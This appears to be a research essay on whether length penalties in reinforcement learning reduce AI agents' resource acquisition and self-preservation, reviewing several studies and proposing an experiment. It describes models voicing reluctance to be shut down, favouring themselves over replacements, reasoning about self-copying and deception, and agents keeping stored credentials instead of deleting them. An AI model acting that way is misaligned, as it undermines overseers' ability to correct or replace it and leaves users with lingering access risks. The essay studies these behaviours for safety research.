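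*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also gives little support to the idea that saving effort makes models more careful. It made eight models follow reasoning patterns that trade rigorous analysis for less effort, and compared them with models guided to avoid those patterns. The effort-saving patterns increased misaligned responses by about 10% on average. The experiment imposed the patterns rather than training the models with a length penalty, so it tests only part of the argument. The paper also found that four Qwen3 models gave more misaligned responses with thinking mode on, so longer reasoning did not protect against misalignment either.

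Training can teach restraint when the reward measures it. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks that involved typing commands and calling external services. Their software scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
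- affecting a wide area
- leaving something that persists

Each task has an allowance for each kind, and the excess is how far the agent's highest score is above that allowance. If a task allows 0.3 for changing data and the agent reaches 0.8, the excess is 0.5. An agent that stays below the allowance gets no extra credit. The software also counts attempts that it blocks.

The reward gives 0.60 for completing the task and 0.20 for gathering enough evidence. It subtracts up to 0.20 for excess authority under its main formula, and separately penalizes blocked actions and forbidden reads. The penalty for the number of actions and repeated loops has a weight of 0.05. Developers can therefore penalize authority and effort separately, and this reward penalizes excess authority far more heavily.

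On 500 new tasks, training raised the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority from 64.4% to 98.5% and cut the share that succeeded with it from 4.6% to 0.8%. Because the trained model also succeeded more often, the fairer comparison is among successful attempts, where the share with excess authority fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because they come from the best of three training runs, which Tu and Tu selected on a subset of the same tasks. Even so, the model improved on 200 tasks of kinds absent from training, which suggests that restraint can generalize, at least within one type of environment.

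### When a length penalty rewards acquisition

A per-token penalty can also encourage an agent to acquire resources. Suppose an agent has to consult a protected database many times during a long task. It can log in each time, or it can use 200 tokens to store a reusable credential that saves 5,000 tokens later in the episode. Both methods give the same correct result.

Without a length penalty, storing the credential and logging in each time get the same reward. Storing it saves a net 4,800 tokens, so a penalty of 0.00005 per token makes its reward 0.24 higher. Training will then favor storing it, even if the user would have preferred a fresh login each time.

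At these figures, storing the credential reduces the penalty on average if the agent has more than a 4% chance of needing it again, because 4% of 5,000 is 200. A penalty meant to discourage waste can therefore encourage an agent to collect access in case it proves useful.

The table extends the example to gains that come at other times, assuming that the result is correct either way and that the penalty applies to all the agent's tokens.

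| Action | Tokens spent | Average tokens saved in the episode | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store access that the agent will use again | 200 | 5,000 | +0.24 |
| Store access with a 10% chance of further use | 200 | 500 | +0.015 |
| Store access useful only after the episode | 200 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Run a short command useful only after the episode | 20 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Carry out a long project useful only after the episode | 4,000 | 0 | −0.2 |
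| Delete stored access before finishing | 20 | 0 | −0.001 |

A length penalty always lowers the reward for an acquisition that helps only after the episode ends, which is the desired effect. But acquisitions that take very few tokens lower the reward so little that the difference would usually be too small to distinguish from noise. Even where dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference, the signal would mostly reflect other differences in length.

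The last row matters because cleaning up also takes tokens. An agent that stores a credential for a good reason should delete it when the task is done. A length penalty lowers the reward for the tokens used to delete it, and a reward that checks only the result doesn't make up the difference. Training can therefore teach the agent to skip the deletion and keep access it needed only temporarily.

The length of an episode also changes the incentive. If developers train an agent on a series of tasks for the same user and score them together, access the agent stores during the first task can save tokens in the fifth. This is side acquisition relative to the first task, but the reward for the series favors it. As agents take on longer jobs, more acquisitions can save more tokens within the episode than they use.

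All these incentives are weaker on tasks the agent rarely completes if the penalty applies only to correct results or shrinks as the solve rate falls.

### Longer reasoning and shutdown

Staying in operation keeps an agent's options open, so researchers often study self-preservation alongside resource acquisition. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning changes what models say about self-preservation. They used 953 two-choice questions, such as how the model feels about its developers unplugging it in favor of a better assistant, and varied reasoning length through the prompt or the model's effort setting.

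As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71 to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about being turned off. With a large reasoning budget, it more often described a reluctance to stop, while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated.

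Gema and colleagues describe the trends across the paper's safety tests as mostly weak or noisy, and they chose the survival questions for closer analysis because the pattern there was clear. On questions about seeking power, eight of the nine models showed no clear change with longer reasoning. With 15 tests and nine models, some clear patterns could arise by chance.

A later study, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), measured self-preservation differently and found that more reasoning reduced it. The study gave models 1,000 scenarios in which a new system scores slightly better than the one in use. Each model advised on each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favored itself in both roles, even though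 the scores were the same each time.

| Model | Reasoning | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low effort | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium effort | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High effort | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 41.6% |

The two studies' results may differ because their tasks differ. The survival questions prompt the model to describe a feeling, and a longer answer leaves more room for that. In the replacement scenarios, the model makes a judgment based on scores, and more reasoning can help it weigh them consistently. Some of the bias may also come from role-play, since a model told that it is a candidate may argue as a candidate would.

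In the replacement study, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preservation rate of 39.9%, and V3.2-Speciale, the variant with a reduced length penalty, had a rate of 44.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because only Speciale used reasoning when answering and the two models had different training data.

In both studies, the models only chose an answer or made a recommendation, and none had the means to prevent a shutdown. Both studies also varied how long an already trained model reasoned, whereas a length penalty changes the model's weights. If shortening the reasoning had the same effect either way, a length penalty would make Claude Sonnet 4 express less reluctance to be shut down and make gpt-oss-20b favor itself more often.

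### What a direct test would require

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical agents with and without a length penalty and then measured whether they acquire extra resources or options. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), which studied reinforcement learning without varying a length penalty, shows why such a comparison needs careful controls. It tested the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training, using 76 prompts that could elicit reasoning about avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying or deception. Another model judged the responses.

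The share of responses with such reasoning was 25.0% after the model learned from worked examples and 38.2% after training on preferences. During reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it peaked at 46.1% at step 200 and then fell to 11.8% in the final model. Whether reinforcement learning appears to increase or decrease this behavior therefore depends on which checkpoints a researcher compares.

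The exact rates are uncertain because two judges agreed on only 55% of responses at the peak, and the 1,024-token limit on responses may have cut off some of the reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues also measured what the model wrote, not what it did.

A feasible experiment could use a small model in an isolated environment like the one Tu and Tu built. They trained their model on two gaming GPUs, with eight attempts at each of 1,500 tasks. Each task would grant enough permissions to complete it and also offer something extra: a key that stays valid, a wider permission, a program that keeps running, or a larger computing quota. Five groups would start from the same weights and receive the same number of updates.

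| Training tasks | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Correct result | Control for the effects of agent training |
| Agent tasks | Correct result, minus a charge per token | Direct effect of a length penalty |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | Control for the effects of mathematics training |
| Mathematics | Correct answer, minus a charge per token | Test for a general habit of restraint |
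| Agent tasks | Correct result, minus a charge for excess authority | Check that the test can detect restraint |

Researchers could also test the first group under a token limit, without retraining it. If its acquisitions fell as much as the second group's, shorter episodes alone would explain the difference, and the length penalty need not have changed the agent's choices.

The extras should vary in how many tokens they take to acquire (20, 200 or 2,000) and in whether they are useless, save tokens later in the episode, or help only with the next task. Based on the reward arithmetic, a length penalty should reduce acquisitions that are useless and take many tokens, barely affect those that take few, and increase those that save tokens within the episode. The choice between narrow and broad permissions, with requests of equal length, would distinguish restraint from brevity, especially in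 the group trained with a length penalty on mathematics.

Software should record what the agent holds when the episode ends, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its intentions. The main measure would be how often the agent acquires resources or options when it has the opportunity, counting only successful attempts at the same tasks. If failed attempts were included, an agent that had become worse at using tools could look more restrained. Researchers should count deletions separately, because a length penalty could reduce both acquisition and cleanup.

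A general measure of influence would be less suitable. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions carry about the states that follow. The paper treats empowerment as a proxy for capability, so an agent that simply does its job better would score higher, and the score can't separate the influence a task needs from surplus influence.

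The experiment would need repeated training runs. Tu and Tu's three runs scored 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% on the same tasks, a spread large enough to hide a penalty's effect or be mistaken for one. If an agent makes surplus acquisitions in 4.6% of attempts, detecting a halving of that rate with 80% probability requires about 1,000 independent attempts per group, and more when several attempts share a task.

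If the model rarely collects extra access to begin with, any reduction could still be too small to measure. Researchers could therefore run a second version of the experiment with a model first trained to collect extra access on some tasks. If a penalty for excess authority removed that habit but a length penalty did not, the result would be strong evidence against the idea that training a model to be brief also makes it less likely to acquire access it doesn't need.
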